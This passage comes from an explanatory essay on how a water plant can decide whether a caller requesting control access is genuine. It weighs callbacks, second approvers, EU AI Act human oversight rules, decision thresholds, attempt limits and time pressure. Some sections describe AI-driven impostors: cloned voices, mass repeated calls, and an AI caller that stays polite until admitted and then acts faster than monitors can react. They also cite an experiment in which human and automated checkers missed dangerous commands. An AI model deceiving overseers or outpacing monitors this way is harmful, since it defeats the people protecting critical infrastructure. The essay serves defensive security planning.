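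The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that the form of the request matters too, perhaps because people read more closely when they can see what the work is for. Users also have more reasons to reject a plan, such as disliking the approach, so the 39% does not measure vigilance. Still, asking a supervisor to approve one request that describes the whole repair seems better than asking them to press "OK" twelve times.

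### The second approver

When the supervisor consults a colleague, the supervisor still makes the decision. A second approver has more power because the session stays closed until both people approve.

In US nuclear missile launch centres, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. This prevents a single officer from launching missiles. It offers much less protection against a forged order, because both officers read the same message. To detect a forgery, they compare a code in the order with sealed codes that they already hold.

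A plant has to guard against the same two dangers. An honest second approver is a good defence against a corrupt or careless supervisor. Against an impostor, everything depends on whether one deception works on both people. The chance that an impostor gets past them is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose each person alone misses 14% of impostors, the rate at which passport officers accepted the wrong photo.

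| How often the second misses an impostor whom the first has missed | Impostors who get past both |
|---|---|
| 14% (the errors are independent) | 2% |
| 50% | 7% |
| Nearly 100% (both rely on the same false evidence) | Nearly 14% |

If the two people's errors are independent, both will be wrong about 2% of the time (0.14 × 0.14 = 0.0196). In the worst case, the plant pays for a second person and gets almost no extra protection. Adding a third or fourth would not help either if they all listened to the same cloned voice.

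Anthropic's experiment shows how this can happen even when two checkers never communicate. The automated check missed 116 of the dangerous commands. Human testers caught 6 of those (about 5%), compared with about 15% of the commands the automated check caught. The commands the software missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Blocking every command that either the software or the testers objected to would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

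The two approvers need different evidence so that they are less likely to make the same mistake. If both call the engineer's number and an attacker has hijacked it, both will talk to the impostor. Instead, the supervisor should make the callback while the second approver, who has not spoken to the caller, checks the pump's readings and the work order. Each should record a decision before seeing the other's.

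People may also check less carefully when they know somebody else is checking. If this raised each person's miss rate from 14% to 25%, an independent pair would still miss only about 6%. If each person's miss rate rose above roughly 37%, the pair would do worse than one careful person.

Requiring two approvals also increases false refusals. The passport officers wrongly rejected 6% of genuine photos. If two people with that error rate must both approve, and their errors are independent, they will turn away nearly 12% of genuine requesters.

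The opposite arrangement, in which either of two people can let the requester in, is common and much riskier. If one supervisor refuses an impostor, the impostor can try the other, which raises the chance of succeeding with at least one of them to 26%. The plant can prevent this by showing each refusal to everyone who could grant the same request.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU has written some of these conditions into law. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which contains the text of the AI Act as of 27 July 2026, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article also calls for them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

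Article 14 covers information and a working control fairly well, but it does not mention time to decide or protection for someone who refuses. Without that protection, a "stop" button is of limited use to an employee who expects trouble for pressing it.

The requirement does not apply yet. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities among the reasons. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometrics and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under Annex I, the Act's list of EU product laws.

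Article 14 adds a two-person check for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that picks out faces in a crowd and searches for them in a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border control and asylum authorities on the grounds that the check is disproportionate.

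The law is right to say "separately", but it does little more to make the two people independent. An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that both may come from the same organisation and that one may be the person operating the system. Both could look at the same photo beside the same suggested match. Passport staff who worked from such suggestions got about half of their decisions wrong. If one close resemblance misled both people, they would be nearer to the bottom row of the table than to the top.

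Most door checks fall outside the two-person requirement. *Annex III* excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, so a reader that compares an engineer's face with their badge does not count as remote identification. The annex does include AI safety components in critical infrastructure, such as the water supply. Since the July amendment, software intended to prevent a dangerous chlorine dose would probably qualify as a safety component, but software that only improves pump efficiency would not.

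Article 14 concerns the systems a facility itself uses, so it would help the supervisor question a face-recognition match but not deal with the night call.

There is still no settled way to show that human oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether the human overseer is effective. A checklist can confirm that the plant has a callback rule and a button that closes the session, but not that staff will use them. Hofling's hospital had a rule against telephone orders, yet most of the nurses in his study were prepared to follow one.

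The plant can test its supervisors by having someone make unannounced calls in an engineer's name, with a cloned voice if the engineer agrees. The test would need quite a few calls, because a supervisor who misses 14% of impostors still has a 22% chance of refusing ten test callers in a row, and about a 5% chance of refusing twenty.

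## How the costs of the two errors set the standard of proof

Every check leaves some doubt, because a genuine engineer can sleep through a callback and an impostor occasionally gets past one. How much doubt the supervisor should accept depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Deriving the rule

Let p be the probability that the requester is hostile, meaning here anyone the supervisor ought to refuse. If the supervisor admits the requester, the plant's expected loss is p times the cost of a false admission. If the supervisor refuses, the expected loss is (1 − p) times the cost of a false refusal. Admitting is the better choice when:

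p × cost of a false admission < (1 − p) × cost of a false refusal

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) and by the cost of a false admission gives:

p / (1 − p) < cost of a false refusal / cost of a false admission

The supervisor should admit the requester only if the odds that the requester is hostile are below the cost of refusing an authorised operator divided by the cost of admitting a hostile requester. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't, so a probability of 1 in 1,000 corresponds to odds of 1 to 999.

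Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, derives an equivalent rule for officials who decide whether to permit something risky, such as a new drug or a nuclear power plant. Kaplow notes that it may be right to deny a nuclear plant its licence even if the probability of a disaster is small. A standard of "more likely than not" would be a poor guide there, because it treats the two errors as equally serious.

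The same reasoning can set a standard for criminal courts. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Günther (2026) says in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* that if a false conviction is therefore ten times as bad as a false acquittal, a judge should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

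Critics of an earlier version of this argument objected that it counts only the costs of mistakes, although one correct decision may be worth more than another. The plant can avoid this problem by measuring the cost of each error as the difference in outcome between the wrong decision and the right one for the same requester. The cost of a false refusal then includes the loss of the repair the real engineer would have made.

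### The water plant in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1 in 1,000 access requests at a plant is hostile, a false admission costs $20 million on average, and a false refusal costs $5,000, mostly from a delayed repair.

Refusing a genuine caller costs $5,000 and admitting a hostile one costs $20 million, so the supervisor should admit a caller only if the odds that the caller is hostile are below 1 to 4,000. Before any check, those odds (the prior odds) are 1 to 999, about four times the limit. The supervisor should therefore not admit anyone on the request alone, even though 999 callers in 1,000 are genuine. Admitting an unchecked caller has an expected cost of $20,000, compared with about $5,000 for refusing one.

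The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a genuine requester is to produce it than an impostor. Dividing the prior odds that the requester is an impostor by this ratio gives the odds after the check. (Kaplow puts the harmful case on top of the ratio and multiplies, which gives the same result.) To get the odds from 1 to 999 down to 1 to 4,000, the supervisor needs evidence at least four times as likely to come from a genuine requester as from an impostor.

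Kaplow stresses that the strength of evidence depends only on its likelihood ratio, which is how often genuine requesters produce it divided by how often impostors do. If 80% of engineers and 80% of impostors can name the plant's pump supplier, a correct answer does not help distinguish them. If 10% of engineers remember who held the torch during a repair last winter and only 0.1% of impostors could find out, a correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 100, even though most engineers could not give it.

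#### A familiar voice

A familiar voice gives a likelihood ratio well below four. The rates in Barrington and Farid's voice-clone study give a ratio of about 1.2 for a listener's judgement that "this is the same person" (92.0% for real recordings, divided by 79.8% for clones) and about 1.7 for the judgement that a voice sounds human (67.4% divided by 39.2%). If the two judgements were independent, the supervisor could multiply the ratios, but the result would be only about 2. The judgements probably overlap, which would make the combined evidence weaker.

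The calculation assumes that every impostor uses a clone. Listeners mistook a different person with a similar voice for the same speaker only 14.3% of the time, so the ratio for impostors who use their own voices is about 6.4, which is enough. With the plant's figures, a familiar voice would be enough if fewer than about one impostor in eight used a clone. It is unsafe to assume so few would, because Barrington and Farid report that a commercial cloning service costs as little as $5 a month.

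#### A callback

Now suppose that 95% of genuine callers pass a callback and 1% of impostors do. Passing has a likelihood ratio of 95, which lowers the odds that the caller is hostile to about 1 to 95,000. That is far below the limit, so the supervisor can open the session.

The table compares four policies over 1,000 requests, leaving aside the time that the checks take:

| Policy | Genuine callers refused | Expected false admissions | Expected loss |
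|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | 0 | 1 | $20 million |
| Admit if the voice is familiar | 80 | 0.8 | $16.4 million |
| Refuse everyone | 999 | 0 | $5 million |
| Admit if the callback succeeds | 50 | 0.01 | $0.45 million |

Relying on the voice costs more than three times as much as refusing everyone. More than half of the remaining loss under the callback policy comes from genuine engineers who didn't pick up the phone, so the plant might save more by giving each engineer a second number than by making the callback stricter.

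A failed callback raises the odds that the caller is hostile to only about 1 to 50, so about 98% of the people the supervisor turns away at this point are real engineers. Refusing them is still right, because admitting such a caller has an expected cost of nearly $400,000. But the supervisor has no reason to treat the caller as a criminal, and engineers will probably take a refusal better if they know it isn't an accusation.

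### How much depends on the invented figures

The manager of a real plant doesn't know what share of requests are hostile, but the callback policy remains the right choice across a wide range of shares. With the same costs, a passed callback justifies granting access as long as fewer than about 1 request in 43 is hostile, and a failed one justifies refusal as long as more than about 1 in 79,000 is. A manager who can't say whether the true figure is 1 in 500 or 1 in 20,000 would choose the same policy for both.

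The cost of a false admission is harder to estimate. It should be an average over everything an impostor might do once inside, which rare catastrophes can dominate. A 1% chance of a $2 billion disaster adds $20 million to the average. An attack on a water supply could also kill people, and managers may reasonably disagree about how to price those deaths, or whether to price them at all.

A passed callback justifies opening the session unless a false admission would cost more than about $475 million on average. Managers may find it easier to judge whether the loss could plausibly exceed that figure than to name an exact amount. Restarting one pump probably couldn't cause a loss that large. Changing the chlorine dose in a large city's water might, and the plant should then ask for stronger evidence than a callback.

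#### Attackers respond to the standard

The share of requests that are hostile also isn't fixed, because attackers go where checks are weak. Kaplow derives a different rule for legal standards that influence how people behave. Under that rule, the right threshold depends on how many harmful acts a slightly stricter standard would deter and how many harmless ones it would discourage, each weighted by what is at stake. The existing share of harmful acts is not part of the formula.

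Kaplow writes about lawsuits and penalties, and a plant's position is mixed. The prior odds matter when the supervisor decides about tonight's caller, but the plant's standard also influences who calls next year. Kaplow says such mixed cases need both analyses.

A record without attacks is therefore weak evidence that the plant can relax its checks. If a new manager sees no impostor in five years of logs and drops the callback to save time, the share of hostile requests could rise once word gets around, because the callback may have been what kept impostors away. An attacker who gives up on one plant can also call another, so some of the public benefit of a strict plant is only a transfer of risk to a lax one.

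### Repeated attempts

An impostor that fails can try again. If each attempt has an independent chance q of getting past a check, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A single attempt to pass the callback succeeds 1% of the time (q = 1%). The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 9.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

A human con artist might not have the patience for 100 calls, but an AI system can make them easily, perhaps all in one night. The extra calls also raise the prior odds that a request is hostile. If 100 hostile calls arrive alongside 999 genuine ones, about 1 request in 11 is hostile, well above the 1 in 43 at which a passed callback stops being good enough. A check can therefore become inadequate during a campaign even if it still distinguishes engineers from impostors as well as it did before.

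The 63% depends on the attempts being independent, and often they won't be. An impostor that has hijacked an engineer's phone number will pass that engineer's callback every time, and without the hijack it may fail every time, so calling again under the same name gains little. Attempts are closer to independent when the impostor uses a different engineer's name each time or calls different plants, because each callback then goes to a different phone, which may be a vulnerable one.

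#### Limits on attempts

The limit on attempts has to depend on how easily an impostor can pass the check. NIST set its ceiling of 100 consecutive failures to balance the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of restoring a locked account. That ceiling is reasonable for codes that are very hard to guess. For a callback that an impostor passes 1% of the time, the plant would have to stop after five attempts to keep the impostor's overall chance of passing below 5%.

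NIST's requirements for fingerprint and face readers show how much a check's strength can depend on the impostor's effort. A reader may accept at most 1 in 10,000 impostors who present their own finger or face, and should wrongly reject fewer than 5% of genuine users. A genuine user is then at least 9,500 times as likely to match as such an impostor. For impostors who present a fake, such as a mask or an artificial fingerprint, the guidelines recommend only that tests show an acceptance rate below 7%. At that rate, a genuine user is only about 14 times as likely to match as the impostor, who would have a 30% chance of getting in within five independent attempts. NIST therefore limits consecutive failures on these readers and requires a delay of at least 30 seconds between attempts after the first few.

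If the plant counts failed attempts only by engineer, an impostor with a staff list of 20 people gets five attempts under each name, or 100 in all. The plant should also count failures across all names.

A limit on failed attempts could let an attacker lock out the real engineer by deliberately failing a few calls in the engineer's name. To reduce this risk, NIST lets a service disregard earlier failures once the user has logged in successfully. At the plant, reaching the limit should close only the telephone route for that request, so that the real engineer can still use a stronger route, such as a hardware key or a visit in person.

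#### Sharing refusals between gates

When a supervisor refuses a caller and tells nobody, the guard at the next gate starts again from odds of 1 to 999 that the caller is an impostor. If the guard knows about the failed callback, the starting odds are about 1 to 50. A successful second callback would lower them to about 1 to 4,800, just inside the limit, provided the two results are independent. After two failures, a single success would lower the odds only to about 1 to 240, which is far too high. With these figures, a requester who has failed twice should have to offer stronger evidence than another callback.

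This arithmetic also applies between plants. A utility that has turned away three false engineers in one evening knows that an unusually high share of that night's access requests are hostile, which its neighbours can't tell from their own logs. If it warns them, they can require a hardware key until morning. The warning is useful even if it doesn't describe the caller's voice or number, which an AI system can change between calls.

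### How rare impostors change the screener

So far, the supervisor's accuracy has been a fixed number. In practice, people judge differently when impostors are rare.

Papesh and Goldinger found in 2014 that people comparing a face with the photo on an ID card miss a larger share of mismatches when mismatches are rare. Participants missed 25% of mismatches when half of the cards belonged to somebody else, but nearly 50% when only 10% did, according to the summary in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*. Warning participants after errors, telling them to deliberate carefully and letting them reconsider did not solve the problem.

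Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, ran three further experiments with 259 students. In the first, matching photos were taken on the same day, and mismatches made up 80%, 50% or 20% of the pairs. In the others, matching photos were taken at least six months or a year apart, as they would be with a real card, and mismatches made up 90%, 50% or 10%. In all three, students became more inclined to accept pairs as matches when mismatches were rare. With the more realistic photos, they also became worse at telling matches from mismatches. The researchers guess that fewer than 1% of airline passengers present a fake ID, so they expect real screeners to make more errors than the students did.

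Experience doesn't seem to prevent this. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) report that security professionals also fail to detect rare fake IDs. However, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites two studies in which the frequency of mismatches did not significantly affect performance. Weatherford and colleagues object that one of these studies used an unusually difficult mismatch for its final test, after showing easier ones to the group that saw mismatches often.

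Under the decision rule, it is rational to accept people on weaker evidence when impostors are rarer. In Weatherford and colleagues' first experiment, students waited two seconds after a wrong refusal and four seconds after a wrong acceptance. A student who knew that only 20% of pairs were mismatches and wanted only to avoid waiting could therefore have accepted every card without looking. For the supervisor, the costs of the two errors differ by a factor of 4,000. The danger is that a supervisor learns from hundreds of uneventful nights how rare impostors are, but not how much harm one could do.

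#### Feedback

The evidence is mixed on whether telling screeners if they were right improves their accuracy. Weatherford and colleagues cite studies in which feedback improved face matching, but in their own experiments it did not help overall. In the second experiment, the shift towards accepting appeared only among students who received feedback.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a bag or a tumour on a scan. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Feedback after every decision made this increase larger. Smaller studies tended to report larger increases, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true effect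 may be smaller.

A likely explanation is that honest feedback is mostly "correct, nothing there", which keeps reminding people how rare targets are. Real screeners may get worse feedback because, as Weatherford and colleagues point out, they are more likely to hear about their wrong refusals than about the fakes they accepted. Telling a supervisor whatever the plant happens to learn about past decisions could therefore make the supervisor more lenient.

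#### Planted test cases

Airports use a different remedy. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, their software inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of real luggage, so screeners see threats more often and get regular feedback. The idea has some laboratory support. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried for missed targets, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. These bursts also increased false alarms.

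In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search for letters on a screen, with planted cases mixed in among ordinary ones. In the last experiment, people looked for two rare letters, one of which appeared in 80% of the planted cases. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which was not statistically significant. False alarms stayed below 2%.

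Planted cases worked even without feedback, apparently because they made targets seem more common. People who received feedback did better overall (75.1% against 68.0%), but their advantage did not clearly depend on whether the block contained planted cases, so the two groups may already have differed. Becker and colleagues still recommend immediate feedback, because without it a planted case that somebody misses can't change their expectations.

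Searching for letters is very different from answering a telephone, but a plant's unannounced test calls to supervisors might also serve as planted cases. A supervisor who gets two real requests and one test call a month will meet an impostor in about a third of all requests. The tests should vary and should resemble the attacks that the plant fears. If every test is a cloned engineer asking about a pump, the supervisor may get better at spotting that but no better at spotting a false contractor in a text chat. Supervisors should also learn the result of each test immediately, and should handle a suspected test exactly as they would a real call.

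### A fixed rule or a fresh calculation each time

The costs of the two errors differ from night to night, and Kaplow observes that the ratio between them can vary by orders of magnitude, so no single threshold suits every case. A supervisor may also know something that whoever wrote the rule did not, such as that pump 3 serves a hospital. The decision rule might therefore seem to call for a new calculation with every request.

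The caller supplies much of the input to this calculation. With the plant's figures, an impostor could get in by persuading the supervisor that a refusal would cost a little over $20,000 instead of $5,000, without having to prove that it is the engineer. The limit would then rise above the prior odds, and a supervisor who followed the calculation would open the session without any check.

The supervisor is also badly placed to estimate the other numbers at three in the morning, and experience lowers their estimate of the risk. A fixed rule avoids these problems because a requester can't talk the supervisor into a different estimate, and the standard doesn't slip after a quiet year. It also gives attackers who learn about it a reason to go elsewhere.

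A fixed rule will sometimes be wrong and cause serious harm. For example, an engineer whose phone is dead may be the only person who can save a failing pump, but the supervisor has to refuse access even when they can see that the story is true. This is a fair objection to having one rule for every request, but a much weaker objection to working out the standard of proof in advance for each kind of request. Günther proposes a similar approach for courts, in which the standard rises with the punishment the law prescribes, so that judges don't have to invent one for each defendant.

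A plant's version could be a short table, again with invented costs and prior odds of 1 to 999:

| Request | Cost of a false admission | Cost of a false refusal | Likelihood ratio needed | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View pump readings | $50,000 | $500 | Below 1 | Ordinary login |
| Control pump 3 | $20 million | $5,000 | 4 | Callback |
| Change the chlorine dose | $2 billion | $5,000 | 400 | Hardware key and a second approver |

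By these figures, the first request needs no evidence, but a login takes so little effort that the plant's staff would want one anyway. A callback, with its ratio of 95, is more than enough for the second request but too weak for the third.

Managers can fill in such a table before any call comes in, with engineers who know what the equipment can do. If circumstances can move a request to a different row, the trigger should be something plant staff can observe for themselves, such as the plant's own pressure alarm, and never the caller's description. An uneasy supervisor may ask for more evidence than the table requires, but never less. That will turn away a few more genuine engineers at $5,000 each, but the plant could afford nearly 4,000 such refusals for every impostor stopped.

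## How much time a check is worth

The figures for the callback so far don't include the time it takes. While the supervisor looks up the engineer's number and waits for an answer, the broken pump may be flooding a basement. The callback is worth the wait only if the answer could change the supervisor's decision and the mistake it prevents would do more harm than the delay.

### The callback with the clock running

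Suppose the fault costs $400 a minute and a callback takes four minutes. The other invented figures stay as they were, with 1 request in 1,000 hostile and a callback that 95% of genuine callers and 1% of impostors pass. The supervisor can admit the caller at once, refuse outright, or call back and decide on the result. The expected losses per request, rounded, are:

| Choice | From waiting | From refusing genuine callers | From admitting impostors | Total |
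|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit at once | $0 | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Refuse outright | $0 | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Call back | $1,600 | $250 | $200 | $2,050 |

The wait now makes up most of the callback's cost, but the callback is still the cheapest choice. Each extra minute adds about $400, so the callback stays the cheapest until it takes about 11 minutes.

With these figures, the supervisor should refuse the caller and deal with the pump some other way if calling back would take more than 11 minutes. Admitting the caller unchecked would become better than calling back only if the callback took about 49 minutes, and refusing would still be better than either.

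That conclusion assumes that somebody else can deal with the pump fairly soon, because a refusal that costs $5,000 is equivalent to 12.5 minutes of the fault. If a refusal left the fault running for two hours, it would cost $48,000. The callback would then be the best choice if it took no more than about 44 minutes. If it took longer, the supervisor would do better to admit the caller.

### When a life is at stake

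Now suppose that pump 3 drains a chamber where a worker is trapped, and that the supervisor can see this on a camera. Each minute of delay adds five percentage points to the chance that the worker drowns, and a refusal adds 60 points. If the plant counts a death as a loss of $10 million, the callback has an expected cost of about $2.3 million and a refusal about $6 million. Admitting the caller at once still costs $20,000, so it is by far the best choice.

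Even an instant callback would not change this, because it would still fail 5% of genuine engineers, at an expected cost of about $300,000.

The answer could reverse again if an impostor could do more damage or if a larger share of requests were hostile. If the session also reached the chlorine dosing, where a false admission costs $2 billion, the expected cost of admitting the caller at once would be $2 million, almost as much as calling back. With a false admission at $20 million, immediate admission is best only while fewer than about one in ten requests of this kind come from impostors. It is easy to believe the share is that low when the supervisor can see the trapped worker, but much harder when the only evidence is the caller's word.

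### What haste does to people who check

A caller who cannot persuade the supervisor to skip a check may still be able to rush it. Most experiments on rushed checks concern faces and written messages.

Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, simulated the pressure of a passport queue. Eighty students each compared 200 pairs of photographs, each pairing a new portrait with a student ID photo at least three months old. Only 15 of the pairs showed two different people. A speed gauge and a picture of the remaining queue showed the students whether they were meeting a target of between 10 and 2 seconds per pair. At the 2-second target, they caught 58% of the mismatched pairs. Overall accuracy was reliably lower at 4 and 2 seconds than at 10. In a second experiment, 60 other students caught 54% of the mismatched pairs at each of the two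 shortest targets.

Time spent on the task did more harm than the targets. In the first experiment, accuracy on impostors fell from 74% in the first fifth of the session to 53% in the last, while accuracy on genuine pairs rose from 66% to 81%. Half the students had started with the slowest target and half with the fastest, so the targets do not explain the decline. The students had become readier to say "same person", not worse at telling faces apart. The likelihood ratio of that answer fell from about 2.5 to 1.7 over the session.

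The rarity of impostors could have caused some of this drift, since it makes people more accepting in other experiments. But it can't be the whole cause, because Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, showed 40 students equal numbers of matches and mismatches and found a similar drift by the end.

These results may not fully apply to guards, because the students had nothing at stake and could not question anyone. Each student also saw only three impostors at each target in the first experiment, so the percentages describe the group and are a poor guide to any one person. But the passport officers tested in Sydney were no better than the public, so inexperience is a weak reason to dismiss the results. Guards also have names and documents to check, which Fysh and Bindemann think could make time pressure worse. The experiments are a fair reason for concern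 about a guard facing a queue at shift change, but they can't show whether a supervisor with a single caller needs two minutes or four.

Permission to take longer does not seem to be enough, since students who had an average of 8 seconds per pair used about 3. Looking for longer may not help much either. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people judged whether video clips really showed the person named. Their wrong answers took longer than their right ones (11.7 seconds against 9.3), probably because the hard clips made them hesitate. A supervisor gains more from four minutes on a callback than from four minutes listening to the same voice.

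An experiment with fraudulent messages is closer to the night call. Lyu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, asked 170 people in China to judge whether messages were legitimate. Half of them had a time limit for each message. The limit reduced scores for distinguishing fraudulent and genuine messages from 2.49 to 1.70, on a scale where zero means guessing. The difference was significant for frauds that threatened a loss, as a caller does when warning of a burning pump, but not for frauds that promised a gain.

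The researchers in that experiment set the limits by rounding up the average time that people without a limit had needed. The limits were therefore not short, and part of the harm may have come from knowing that a clock was running. *How much time to figure out how to get where?*, a study of route planning on maps, is consistent with this. It tested the effects of giving people less time, making them wait, and telling them that the task was urgent. Only the urgent messages increased the pressure and stress that people felt.

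Time pressure usually has a modest effect on judgement. *Email fraud* found that people under time pressure judged fewer emails correctly, but it describes the influence as small. A careful supervisor who is rushed can still judge a request, but less reliably, at a time when the caller wants the supervisor to rely on that judgement.

### Detection, delay and response

Engineers who protect buildings have their own way of calculating what time is worth. *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (Rivera, Robinson and colleagues, 2013), a report from the US nuclear security laboratory Sandia, describes an intrusion as a race. The intruder must finish a series of tasks, such as breaking a door and reaching a target. The guards can stop the intruder only if they detect the intrusion while the remaining tasks will take longer than their response.

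Time that passes before detection does not help the guards. A lock that takes an hour to pick gives no protection if nobody notices the person picking it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Security Effectiveness Analysis Overview* (2015) defines delay as slowing the adversary down after detection.

The last point at which detection still leaves enough time is the critical detection point. Engineers find it by counting backwards from the end of the attack. Training slides called *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology* give an example of a theft in which guards need 100 seconds to respond. The table adds an invented first task and invented chances of detection:

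| Thief's task | Duration | Time left when the task begins | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break through a door | 20 seconds | 130 seconds | 50% |
| Free the item from its tie-downs | 60 seconds | 110 seconds | 80% |
| Leave by the emergency exit | 10 seconds | 50 seconds | 99% |
| Cross to the fence | 30 seconds | 40 seconds | 0% |
| Climb the fence | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 0% |

The critical detection point is the start of work on the tie-downs, when the thief still needs 110 seconds to get away. The alarm on the emergency exit is the most reliable of the three, but it sounds when the thief needs only 50 more seconds.

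Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, published a way of turning such a timeline into a probability on a programmable calculator. The name stands for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. As Rivera and colleagues give it, the formula is:

P(interruption) = Σᵢ [(1 − D₁) × … × (1 − Dᵢ₋₁)] × Dᵢ × C × P(R < Tᵢ + … + Tₙ)

Here Dᵢ is the chance of detecting the intruder during task i, C is the chance that the alarm message reaches the guards, R is their response time and Tᵢ is the duration of task i. Each term in the sum is the chance that the guards miss the intruder at every earlier task, detect them at task i, and arrive before the last task ends.

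If the times are exact and the message always gets through, the door adds 0.5 and the tie-downs add 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The exit adds nothing, so the guards interrupt the theft 90% of the time. If they took 115 seconds to respond instead of 100, detection at the tie-downs would come too late, and they would interrupt the theft 50% of the time.

Real times vary, and EASI represents them with normal distributions. If the gap between the thief's remaining time and the guards' response has a standard deviation of 18 seconds, the 90% falls to about 76%, because the guards sometimes arrive too late even though they arrive in time on average. Rivera and colleagues warn that the data behind such figures are often limited, with many tests repeated six times or fewer.

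#### A requester who is already inside

MacDonald, Clements and colleagues (2013) extended this method to computer networks in *Cyber/Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration*. They modelled an electrical substation with a switch that an attacker could open by hand or through a computer. The attacker does not need to escape, so the race ends when the switch opens.

The same is true of an impostor in the plant's control system. If it needs five seconds to send a harmful command and the supervisor needs 90 seconds to react and cut the connection, the last factor in the formula is practically zero after admission, however good the monitoring is. The critical detection point and almost all the useful delay therefore come before the supervisor opens the session.

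The callback is therefore the last check that can stop an impostor. If it exposes 99% of impostors, a monitor who notices 90% of the rest does so too late to stop any more. If the controller held each dangerous command for ten minutes before carrying it out, the monitor could intervene in time, and the plant would stop 99.9% of impostors.

Rivera and colleagues note that an intruder does best to avoid notice until the critical detection point and then hurry. An AI caller might therefore be patient and polite with the supervisor, then issue commands faster than any person could follow.

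Some attacks take longer than this. An intruder who does not know the plant may have to explore it first, and the Binance attackers spent months inside before the theft. Harm can also come well after a command, since a wrong chlorine dose takes time to reach anyone's tap. A method developed at Sandia National Laboratories therefore allows for a facility recovering from a successful attack before serious consequences follow. A plant can count on that time only if it knows how long each kind of damage takes. MacDonald and colleagues found that data on how long computer safeguards delay an attacker were not widely available.

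### Checking until the evidence is strong enough

A supervisor who is still unsure may want to check a little more. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a formal version of this, the sequential test, in the 1940s. The tester updates the likelihood ratio after each piece of evidence and stops when the ratio reaches either of two limits, so the amount of evidence is not fixed in advance.

Wald's approximate limits follow from the error rates that the tester will accept. For the plant they are:

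admit when the ratio reaches (1 − false refusal rate) / false admission rate

refuse when it falls to false refusal rate / (1 − false admission rate)

With a false refusal rate of 5% and a false admission rate of 1%, the supervisor admits the requester when the likelihood ratio reaches 95 and refuses when it falls to about 1/20. A passed callback has a ratio of 95 and a failed one has a ratio of about 1/20, so one callback is enough to decide either way. With weaker checks, the supervisor would need several.

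Stopping early saves a lot of time on average. In *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a fixed-length test of whether a coin was fair or biased needed 280 tosses, while the sequential test needed an average of about 138 if the coin was fair and 139 if it had the expected bias. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) recounts Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz's proof that no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) calculates the saving for evidence that arrives as a continuous, noisy stream. The saving is between 36% and 75% when the two permitted error rates are equal. When they differ, it can shrink to almost nothing in extreme cases, but the paper's formula gives at least 47% for the plant's rates of 1% and 5%.

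#### The plant's two limits

The limits can also be based on the supervisor's possible losses. If a four-minute callback is the only check available, it is worth making when the chance that the caller is hostile is between about 1 in 10,700 and 1 in 64. The supervisor loses less by admitting the caller at once if the chance is lower, and by refusing at once if it is higher. The range would be wider, from 1 in 79,000 to 1 in 43, if the callback took no time.

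The chance that the caller is an impostor starts at 1 in 1,000, which is inside the range, and either result of the callback moves it outside. After a failed callback, trying the engineer's second number would be worthwhile only if it took less than about two minutes and an impostor who could defeat a callback to one phone would not automatically be able to defeat a callback to the other.

*On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) notes that the two-limit test is generally no longer the best one when pieces of evidence depend on each other. A supervisor who counted a text message and a call to the same hijacked phone as two checks would reach the upper limit too soon.

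Sequential tests are also slow in unclear cases. When the coin's bias was smaller than the testers had planned for, the average rose to 234.5 tosses. A caller who answers every question almost well enough could likewise keep a supervisor busy all night, so the plant needs a time limit, after which the supervisor refuses access.

According to *Urgency Promotes Affective Disengagement*, urgency changes a person's threshold for making a decision. A hurried supervisor may collect the same kinds of evidence as a calm one but settle for less of it. If the plant has written down beforehand how much evidence is required, the supervisor can at least notice when they are accepting less.

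### Urgency as evidence

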